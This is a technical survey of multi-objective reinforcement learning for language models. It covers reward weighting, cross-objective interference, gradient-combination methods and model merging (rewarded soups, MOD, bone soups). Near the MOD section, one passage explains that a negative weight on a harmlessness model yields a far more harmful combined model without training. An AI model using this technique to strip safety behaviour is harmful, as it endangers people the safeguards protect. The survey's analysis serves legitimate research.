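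DVAO and CorrGRPO rank the responses in a group exactly as GRPO does, and they also fail the test that motivated GDPO. In the two-response example, DVAO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, and CorrGRPO gives ±0.5 in both cases. Yet each beat GDPO in its own paper, which casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' explanation that GRPO falls short because it gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. The size of the updates from one group to the next may matter more.

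However, the rankings of these methods don't carry over well between papers. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics test, DVAO scored 40.0%, slightly below GDPO. It was also the most affected by corrupted length rewards, losing 10.2 points when 30% of them were wrong. Jiang and colleagues had warned that a noisy reward has a large influence in DVAO because it varies a lot. Wang and colleagues' own method, SA-MRPO, keeps GDPO's separate normalisation but lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum, which suits an easy objective like length.

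### Use in practice

GDPO can be turned on with a single setting in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Researchers have used it to train search agents and, in *C-MORAL* (2026), to design molecules. *AesCode* (2026) uses it with seven rewards for code that produces images, and leaves out any reward that doesn't apply to a particular response.

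NVIDIA's openly released *Nemotron 3 Nano* model, from a month before the GDPO paper, controls length differently. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a training method that compares the lengths of responses to the same prompt and shifts reward from longer responses to shorter ones. The shortest response can receive a further bonus, but only if its quality score is high enough relative to the group. This bonus is a conditioned reward that uses a learned score as its condition instead of a correctness check.

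## Why combined training makes some objectives worse

When NVIDIA's researchers rewarded reasoning models for brevity as well as correct answers, the models often became less accurate on hard problems. Yining Lu and Meng Jiang of the University of Notre Dame study this kind of loss in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They use the term *cross-objective interference* for cases where training on a combined score improves some objectives while another gets worse. They tested nine methods of combining rewards to see whether any avoids this, and derived a condition meant to show which objective will get worse.

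### Six datasets and nine methods

Lu and Jiang used nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets covering mathematics, instruction following, programming, safety and summarisation. Each dataset pairs a main task with one or two further objectives. Nearly all the rewards are simple rules, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the results.

Most of the detailed experiments use MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three rewards that are each 0 or 1. A response earns the accuracy reward if its final answer is correct. It earns the clarity reward if it marks its answer and sets out its steps in order, and the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average response so far in training. That average falls as responses get shorter, so the model can always earn more reward by writing less. The length reward in the GDPO experiments was milder, because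 a response within 4,000 tokens earned nothing extra for being shorter.

Five of the nine methods combine the rewards into one score, and the other four compute a gradient for each reward and combine those. Most runs used REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to PPO and GRPO, without *clipping*, the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability.

A drop in an objective's score from its peak counts as interference if it is larger than both 15% of the score's range during training and the score's usual fluctuation between evaluations. At least one other objective must also improve after that peak. With equal weights, for example, the mathematics accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. The drop of 0.14 is 29% of the range, so it counts as interference even though the model ended far better at mathematics than it began.

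Lu and Jiang set the 15% threshold after seeing some of the results, so it means little whether a fall is just above or just below it. The threshold lies between the largest fall when they trained on accuracy alone (11%) and the smallest fall in a set of combined runs (23%).

### Accuracy alone and in company

Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs on MATH-500, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. The runs cover three models and ten methods: the original nine plus COVER, which Lu and Jiang developed. Eight of the cases were on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, ten on its instruction-tuned version, and only one on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With GRPO, which does use clipping, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, again almost entirely on the two Qwen2.5 models.

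The instruction-tuned model was the worst affected. Its accuracy in mathematics was 0.48 before training and fell to between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except PAMA.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Clarity | Length in tokens |
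|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Adding the other two objectives lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Conciseness seems the likely cause, since the model trained on it alone ended up writing two tokens per response. Clarity seems harmless, because training on accuracy alone already produced most of it. But the comparison has no run trained on just accuracy and clarity, which would have shown whether conciseness caused the drop.

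Whether the combined training failed is also debatable. Its three final scores add up to 2.32, compared with 2.03 for the model trained on accuracy alone (whose conciseness score was 0.597). The comparison is rough, because each run measures conciseness against its own average. Still, equal weights reward a point of brevity as much as a point of accuracy, and the results were consistent with that. Much of what Lu and Jiang call interference may be the result of a bad choice of weights and rewards.

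The same thing happened on two other tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage, meaning how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary, fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Faithfulness rose, but it measured only how much of the model's wording appears in the reference, so a summary of four well-chosen tokens can score well.

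Interference did not occur on GSM8K, the set of simple word problems, or on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset. The safety result is very weak evidence, because the harmlessness score came from a classifier for toxic language and was already 0.999 before training.

### The nine methods compared

The methods differ most clearly on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as a required format. The primary objective is the share of instructions that a response follows. The "helpfulness" reward is only a word count, capped at 150 words, so it conflicts with conciseness. The model is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

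| Method | How it balances the objectives | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal, fixed weights | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | Raises the weight of objectives with large gradients that also help the others | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | Maximises the primary objective within limits on the others | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Tchebycheff | Raises the weight of objectives far below their best score so far | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
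| PAMA | Adapts MGDA's rule to set weights on rewards | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | Takes the shortest mixture of the gradients | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Keeps the sizes of the gradients in balance | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | Treats the mixture of gradients as a bargaining problem | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | Favours objectives whose losses fall slowly | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

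Several of the sophisticated methods did much worse than equal weights. The Tchebycheff method ended up producing one-token responses, and PAMA ended up producing responses of the maximum length.

The Lagrangian method, which adjusts its weights as Safe RLHF does, protected the primary objective best, but conciseness fell below the required minimum of 0.85. One likely reason is that the multipliers grow slowly. They start at zero and increase at each step by 0.01 times the shortfall, so a shortfall of 0.27 adds only 0.27 to the multiplier over 100 steps.

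On MATH-500, the Lagrangian method had limits of 0.9 on clarity and conciseness. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods ended with the highest accuracy, 0.44, but accuracy had fallen by at least 0.10 from its peak. Their responses were also three to four times as long as those of COVER, the next best method.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang's main theoretical result concerns a single small training step. Take one prompt, and let $s(y)$ be the combined score of response $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward on one objective. As in the formula for the best policy, the step multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The current policy now plays the part of the reference model:

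$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. If it is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, and $Z$ is close to $1 + \eta \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. This gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big]$$

A response therefore becomes more likely if its score is above average and less likely if it is below. Multiplying by $r(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in the objective's expected reward:

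$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)\,\big(s(y) - \bar s\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

A training step improves an objective if the objective's reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that responses with a high reward on the objective also tend to have a high combined score. If the covariance is negative, the step makes the objective worse.

Suppose a policy gives a long, correct response and a short, wrong one equally often. The weights are 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on brevity, so the correct response has a combined score of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7. With two responses, the covariance is the product of their probabilities, the difference in reward and the difference in score:

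$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,s) = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times (-0.4) = -0.1$$

A step of size 0.1 lowers expected accuracy by about 0.01. After 100 such steps, the policy gives the correct response 2% of the time.

When the score is a weighted sum of rewards, an objective's covariance with the score is the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward, including its own. In the example, accuracy's covariance with the score is $0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times (-0.25) = -0.1$, so accuracy gets worse. It would improve only if its weight were above 0.5. A conditioned reward protects the primary objective under the same law because it always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so the covariance can't be negative.

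Lu and Jiang prove that the law also holds with clipping, as long as clipping removes only a small part of the update.

### Declines that the law misses

The table compares the law's predictions with the results of training with equal weights. An objective should decline when a large share of prompts have negative covariance.

| Objective | Change in test score | Prompts with negative covariance |
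|---|---|---|
| IFEval, helpfulness | Fell by 0.04 | 42% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | Fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 | 0% |
| MBPP, tests passed | Fell from 0.565 to 0.424 | 0% |
| XSum, coverage | Fell from 0.241 to 0.054 | 2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Rose from 0.390 to 0.717 | 29% |

The law does not predict the three large declines. The one decline it does predict is barely larger than the variation between runs. In the last row, many prompts have negative covariance even though the objective improved a great deal. The law is better at tracking progress. On GSM8K, for instance, the covariance of accuracy was about six times as large while accuracy was rising as it was after accuracy levelled off.

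The misses are more likely to come from differences between the law's setting and real training than from the law describing only one update, which is Lu and Jiang's explanation. The law treats each prompt separately and adjusts probabilities directly, whereas an update to a real model's parameters affects every prompt at once. Lu and Jiang's explanation can't fully account for the misses, because if every small step raises accuracy, a long series of them should too.

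The choice of prompts may matter too. Lu and Jiang measured covariance on the training problems and accuracy on the test problems. They trained on only 300 problems from MATH-500, and a run of 315 steps goes through these more than 30 times. A model could learn to answer familiar problems correctly in very few words, which would keep the covariance positive, while losing the longer reasoning it needs for new ones. Measuring accuracy on the training problems would help test this.

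Comparing the directions of the objectives' gradients, the usual way to measure conflict, also did not reveal the problem. The gradients were mostly perpendicular or pointed in slightly similar directions throughout training, much as in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments on forgetting.

To explain why Qwen3 suffered so much less than Qwen2.5, Lu and Jiang offer a second theorem about when training on a combined score reaches the best policy. It requires

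$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\; s^*\,\gamma \;>\; 2B\,\sigma_{\max}$$

where $p^*$ is the probability of the best response, $s^*$ its score, $B$ a bound on all scores, and $\gamma$ the strength of the gradient signal. The factor $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a small change in the parameters can move the model's next-token scores, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the least.

The theorem's assumptions rule this condition out, so the difference between the models remains unexplained. The assumptions cap each token's probability at $1-\epsilon$, so for a response of $L$ tokens, $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is at most $1/(L\epsilon)$. Since $\gamma$ is at most about $\sqrt{L}\,\epsilon\,\sigma_{\min}$, the left side can't exceed roughly $B\sigma_{\min}/\sqrt{L}$, which is always smaller than the right side.

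### Raising a weight when covariance is low

COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) turns the law into a training method. It replaced a similar method, CTWA, that Lu and Jiang proposed in the first version of their paper. COVER starts with equal weights and keeps a running average $\bar c_k$ of the covariance between each objective's reward and the training signal. If the average is below a target $c_k^*$, the objective's weight rises:

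$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\!\big(0.05 \times \max(0,\; c_k^* - \bar c_k)\big)$$

An objective's weight never falls, although its share of the total weight can. The weights are calculated from numbers that training already produces, so the extra computation is negligible.

The table shows the effect of different targets for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three runs.

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
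|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 (default) | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The default target made no difference. The highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness by 0.10. Training on accuracy alone reached an accuracy of 0.535, so the highest target closed a little under half of the gap.

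The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so in those runs COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A developer could do the same with a fixed schedule, or start with a higher weight. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights only on IFEval, where fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave slightly worse instruction following (0.68 against 0.71) and slightly better helpfulness (0.76 against 0.73). This is weak evidence that the timing of the changes matters.

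COVER did best on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in a comparison of single runs. Accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak with equal weights and 0.04 with COVER, which ended with the highest accuracy of the ten methods, 0.65. On MBPP, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but the model still passed fewer tests than before training, and conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720.

COVER failed completely on XSum. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. With a target of 0.15 and a covariance of zero, a weight takes more than 90 steps to double. Coverage's share reached 68% by the end, but coverage did not recover.

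### Dynamic reward weighting

The "Dynamic" method in the comparison comes from earlier work that Lu did with colleagues at Amazon. They noticed that some objectives stop improving much sooner than others, so training with fixed weights wastes effort on objectives the model has already learned. They proposed two remedies.

The first method is for developers who have chosen how to weight the objectives. It records the best trade-offs reached so far and measures the *hypervolume*, which is the volume of outcomes that those trade-offs dominate. When a new version of the model enlarges this volume, the method multiplies all rewards by a larger factor, between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the balance between the objectives unchanged.

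In standard GRPO, this factor should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Yet with weights that favour accuracy, Lu and colleagues report 85.0% accuracy with the method and 83.2% without it. The difference is probably due to chance, so it gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

The second method changes the weights themselves, using each objective's gradient $g_i$:

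$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\right)$$

The weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large, which suggests it can still improve a lot, or if improving it also improves the others. In training, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy.

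The table compares this method with equal fixed weights when training Qwen3-8B, evaluated on MATH-500. RLOO is another reinforcement learning algorithm. Each figure is an average over all the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Dynamic | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
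| REINFORCE | Dynamic | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 82.0% | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Dynamic | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

The main gain was shorter responses at about the same accuracy. Training took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method, even though Lu and colleagues computed the gradients for the weights from the middle layers only.

Qwen3 is also the family in which the three objectives tend to improve together. Lu and colleagues found only limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses meant lower accuracy. In the later study, dynamic weights performed about the same as equal ones on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, with a final accuracy of 0.361 against 0.359. The method seems to speed up training mainly when the objectives are compatible.

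### Combining gradients

Dynamic weighting uses gradients to set weights on the rewards. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses them to choose the direction of the update. It looks for the mixture of the objectives' gradients with the smallest length:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big\|^2 \qquad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If this length is above zero, a small enough step in that direction improves every objective. If it is zero, no direction improves them all, and training stops.

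Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA improves all the objectives it mixes at the same rate. The smallest gradient therefore limits progress on all of them, and a small gradient often belongs to an objective that has little left to gain. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before looking for the shortest mixture.

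Suppose two objectives have perpendicular gradients with lengths of 2 and 1. The table shows how fast the first objective improves relative to the second. The results for dynamic weighting are for equal starting weights and one update with $\eta/\mu = 0.1$.

| Method | Improvement, first objective to second |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 to 1 |
| Dynamic weighting | 5.4 to 1 |
| MGDA | 1 to 1 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 2 to 1 |
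| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 4 to 1 |

MGDA and dynamic weighting have opposite effects. With two objectives, the first version of GAPO just averages the rescaled gradients, because they have equal length and the shortest mixture of two such gradients is always their midpoint. The second version takes the same direction as equal weights when the gradients are perpendicular.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, using Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The share of harmless responses on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 69% to 84% with the first version of GAPO and to 80% with MGDA, but stayed about the same, at 68%, with Safe RLHF. GAPO was also slightly more helpful than MGDA. Li and colleagues suspect that the model already nearly met the limit on harm, so Safe RLHF's multiplier soon fell and training gave harmlessness little weight.

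Li and colleagues graded the results with the same reward models they used in training, but GPT-4o also rated the first version of GAPO highly on both objectives. They tested only one model. An appendix describes the update differently, applying the mixture's weights to the original gradients. With two objectives, this would make the first version an ordinary equal weighting.

A variant called P-GAPO lets users set the balance between objectives by weighting the rescaled gradients. It gave better trade-offs than MORLHF at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse ones at 0.2 and 0.8. MGDA doesn't let users choose the balance. Chen and colleagues built RACO on a related method, but it starts from the user's weights.

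MGDA did far worse in Lu and Jiang's tests. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. On IFEval, it maximized the word-count reward but barely improved instruction following. These results fit Li and colleagues' criticism that MGDA focuses on objectives that are already nearly satisfied.

Rescaling also has a drawback, according to *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026). If every gradient has the same length, the lengths no longer distinguish a finished objective from one that still needs work. The paper's alternative uses the sizes of the losses when calculating the mixture, then applies the mixture to the original gradients.

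All these methods need a separate gradient for each objective, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Li and colleagues save memory by using only the last layer's gradients to work out the mixture.

Gradient methods are designed for objectives that pull the parameters in opposite directions. *OrthAlign* addresses the same problem by giving each objective its own set of directions in parameter space, perpendicular to those of the other objectives. But if the gradients are already nearly perpendicular, as in Lu and Jiang's experiments, there is little such conflict to remove. Xu, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, look for the cause in the training data instead, and use reward models to identify examples that help every objective.

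### Larger models and repeated runs

Interference also occurs in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lu and Jiang trained five such models on MATH-500 or a set of algebra problems. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and only from 0.23 to 0.19 on DeepSeek-7B-Chat. All four ended up writing about 100 tokens per response. Qwen3-8B-Base improved on every objective, like the smaller model in its family, and still wrote about 650 tokens.

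The evidence that the extra objectives reduce accuracy is fairly strong. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the difference in accuracy between training on accuracy alone and training on all three objectives is almost six times its standard error across runs. The DVAO paper by Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba reports a similar effect, in which adding a length reward to GRPO training lowered the larger model's accuracy by about six points. We don't know whether models as capable as today's best would lose as much. A milder length reward might also do less damage at any model size.

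The evidence for particular remedies is much weaker. COVER's best gain in accuracy is about 2.5 times its standard error, and it comes from the best of six targets. The comparison of all ten methods on MATH-500 shows one run each, on a test set of only 100 problems.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, final accuracy with equal weights averaged 0.30 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A target of 0.10 raised the average to 0.45 and made the runs much more consistent, although the same target had not helped the smaller model. With a target of 0.40, the best setting for the smaller model, accuracy at step 210 averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.28, which is possible only if accuracy had fallen to zero in two of the three runs.

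## Merging separately trained models in rewarded soups

In Lu and Jiang's experiments, accuracy often fell when one model had to learn accuracy, clarity and brevity together. Instead of training one model on a combined score, a developer can train a separate model on each reward and merge the finished models. The developer can then choose the balance between objectives after training, or let the user choose it. The objectives usually have equal rank in this approach.

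### One training run per reward

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the best-known method of this kind. The developer starts with one model that already follows instructions and runs reinforcement learning from that same starting point once for each reward. This gives $n$ sets of parameters, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$. To get a particular balance, the developer averages them, parameter by parameter:

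$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in the helpful model and 0.70 in the safe one, averaging them with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.54. The averaged model is the same size as the originals and answers just as fast. Without more training, the developer can use the user's weights as the shares, or try several mixtures on held-out prompts and keep the best.

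Rewarded soups need fewer training runs than MORLHF, and the difference grows quickly with the number of objectives. To cover the reward weights in steps of 0.1, MORLHF needs 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three, while rewarded soups need two and three.

### Why averaging parameters can work

Neural networks are not linear, so the average of two good networks can be useless. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. An attention layer relates words to each other using the product of two matrices, $Q$ and $K$. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves as before. But the average of $Q$ and $-Q$ is zero, so averaging the two models breaks the layer.

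A shared starting point makes such mismatches unlikely, because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way. Over short distances, a network's output is roughly linear in its parameters. If $f(\theta)$ stands for the model's predictions and $\theta_i = \theta_0 + \Delta_i$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, then

$$f\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big) \approx f(\theta_0) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla f(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta_i \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, f(\theta_i)$$

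The averaged model therefore predicts roughly what the developer would get by running the separate models and averaging their outputs. On image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that averaging the outputs worked better, but it doubles the computation needed for each answer.

The method relies on *linear mode connectivity*, which Rame and colleagues define to mean that the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a developer could match those average scores by picking one of the models at random for each prompt. In the experiments, the averaged models usually scored higher than this, but the only proof covers a simplified case with quadratic rewards, so Rame and colleagues present the property as a working hypothesis.

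### The 2023 results

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B and are now of historical interest. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues trained a separate model on each reward, and also ran MORLHF with a range of weights on the two rewards.

The two methods produced fronts of similar shape. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. MORLHF did better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367 for the soup), while the soup did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Both scored 0.140 in image captioning.

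The other language tasks were answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. The reward models for these tasks all scored whether a response was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. Their scores were unlikely to conflict much, so these tests are weaker evidence about merging for objectives that can conflict, such as helpfulness and safety.

A harder case was a model that locates objects in pictures, because training it on small objects made it worse at large ones. Averaging models trained separately for small, medium and large objects brought performance back to about the level of the starting model, and training one model on all three rewards together did no better. Averaging did not remove the conflict, but a user who cared mostly about small objects could still choose a mixture that favoured them.

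Soups did worse than MODPO in Zhou and colleagues' tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the conflict is stronger.

### Combining predictions at every token

If parameter averaging is an approximation to averaging predictions, a developer might prefer to combine the predictions themselves. Shi and colleagues do this in multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every model gives its probability for each possible next token. MOD raises each probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results and picks the token with the highest product:

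$$y_t = \arg\max_{v}\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\,w_i}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far.

The rule follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Each specialist is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, so with weights that sum to one,

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

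This is exactly the policy that MORLHF is meant to produce. In the two-response example from the first section, the helpfulness policy produces A 73% of the time and the safety policy produces it 12% of the time. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, raising each policy's probability to its weight and multiplying the results gives 0.51 for A and 0.34 for B. After rescaling these to add up to one, A has a 60% share, the same as when training on the weighted sum.

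The equality holds for whole responses and perfectly trained specialists. MOD only approximates it because it picks one token at a time, and a token that looks best now may lead to a worse response overall.

MOD's total reward was 12.8% higher than a rewarded soup's when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. MOD did better than MORLHF on summaries but worse at balancing harmlessness with humour, and it did slightly worse than MODPO on safety. MOD always picks the top token instead of sampling, so Shi and colleagues could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model. Some of its lead in reward may come from drifting further from that model.

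MOD also works on models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination beat that model on coding (45.1 against 41.7), mathematics and general reasoning, and almost never produced toxic text. With equal weights, its coding score fell to 22.0, below all three original models, so a developer still has to test each mixture.

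Negative weights also create a security problem, because a negative weight on harmlessness rewards harm. As Shi and colleagues lowered that weight from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model became far more dangerous than the one trained for helpfulness alone. Anyone who has both models and controls the weights can do this without any training. With the same weights, the soup just repeated one word.

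### Training the specialists on mixed rewards

Another improvement keeps the averaging of parameters but changes what each model learns. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show why plain soups can fall short using a model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). The second falls off four times as steeply in the $y$ direction, so a good compromise should stay closer to $y = -1$, but a plain average doesn't account for this. The table shows the result for a user who weights the rewards equally.

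| Method | $x$ | $y$ | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the weighted sum | 2.00 | −0.60 | −2.60 |
| Soup with equal shares | 2.00 | 0.00 | −3.50 |
| Soup with the best possible shares | 2.43 | −0.43 | −2.86 |
| Bone soup | 2.00 | −0.58 | −2.60 |

The equal soup isn't on the Pareto front, because training on a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, would give a higher score on both.

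A bone soup averages two models that were each trained on both rewards, one with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and the other with 0.6 and 0.4. These models are closer to the compromise between the rewards before they are averaged, so averaging is less likely to go wrong.

Since no model in the soup is a pure specialist, the user's weights no longer work as the shares. For two objectives, if each model puts a weight $b$ on its main reward, the shares $\lambda$ must solve

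$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} b & 1-b \\ 1-b & b \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $b = 0.8$, a user who wants weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gets the first model unchanged. A user who cares only about the first objective gets shares of 1.33 and −0.33, which extrapolate beyond the first model. Using the user's weights directly as shares was less reliable and did worse than a plain soup in one of three question-answering tests.

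Xie and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the hypervolume of each front, where higher is better. Rewards-in-Context puts the desired rewards in the prompt.

| Objectives | Rewarded soup | MOD | Rewards-in-Context | Bone soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
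| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

Bone soups clearly beat plain soups in all three tests, though no people judged the responses. Xie and colleagues also report that bone soups sometimes beat MORLHF on question answering, which is harder to believe. A perfectly trained MORLHF policy has the highest possible weighted reward for its KL penalty, so a merged model can beat it only if the MORLHF training fell short or the merged model drifted further from the starting model. Further drift is quite possible, because they finish by moving the merged parameters a further 10% to 50% away from the starting model. The hypervolumes for MORLHF also come from fronts with only two or three points, compared with about ten for the soups, and a sparse front covers less area.

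### Training runs, stored models and cost per answer

The table compares the costs for $n$ objectives and $N$ different sets of weights.

| Method | Training runs | Models to store | Models to run per token | What the models must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | $N$ | $N$ | 1 | Nothing |
| Rewarded soup | $n$ | $n$ | 1 | Architecture and starting point |
| Bone soup | $n$, plus short trials to choose $b$ | $n$ | 1 | Architecture and starting point |
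| MOD | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ | Vocabulary |

The right choice depends on how often the weights change. A company that wants one fixed balance for all its users can merge the models once, delete the originals and generate answers with no extra computation. If every user has different weights, soups need a separate merged copy for each, while MOD can serve them all from the same loaded models but needs $n$ times the computation for each token. Training small adapters on top of a shared model, as Rame and colleagues did with LLaMA, reduces the storage for all these methods.

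*Which Preferences to Train On?* raises the more basic objection that merging produces intermediate models nobody has trained for the balance they are supposed to strike. They come from a formula, which has to be checked for each set of objectives. The next section describes how training one model to take the objectives' weights as input avoids this.

### What weighted sums can reach

MORLHF, MOD and soups all aim at the policies that maximise a weighted sum of rewards. Researchers disagree about whether these include every policy on the Pareto front. Lu and colleagues say that fixed weights provably miss some. On a graph of two rewards, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum moves the line outwards, and the maximum is where it last touches the set of achievable outcomes. If the front has a dent, the line last touches the set on either side of the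 dent and never at the bottom, whatever its slope.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the Pareto front has no dents if policies may randomise. Given any two policies, a third can toss a coin to choose which one to follow, and its expected rewards lie halfway between theirs. Biasing the coin gives every other point on the line between them. The set of achievable outcomes is therefore convex, so every policy on the front maximises a weighted sum of the rewards for some choice of positive weights. If a policy must always act the same way in the same situation, it can't toss a coin, and weighted sums can miss part of the front.

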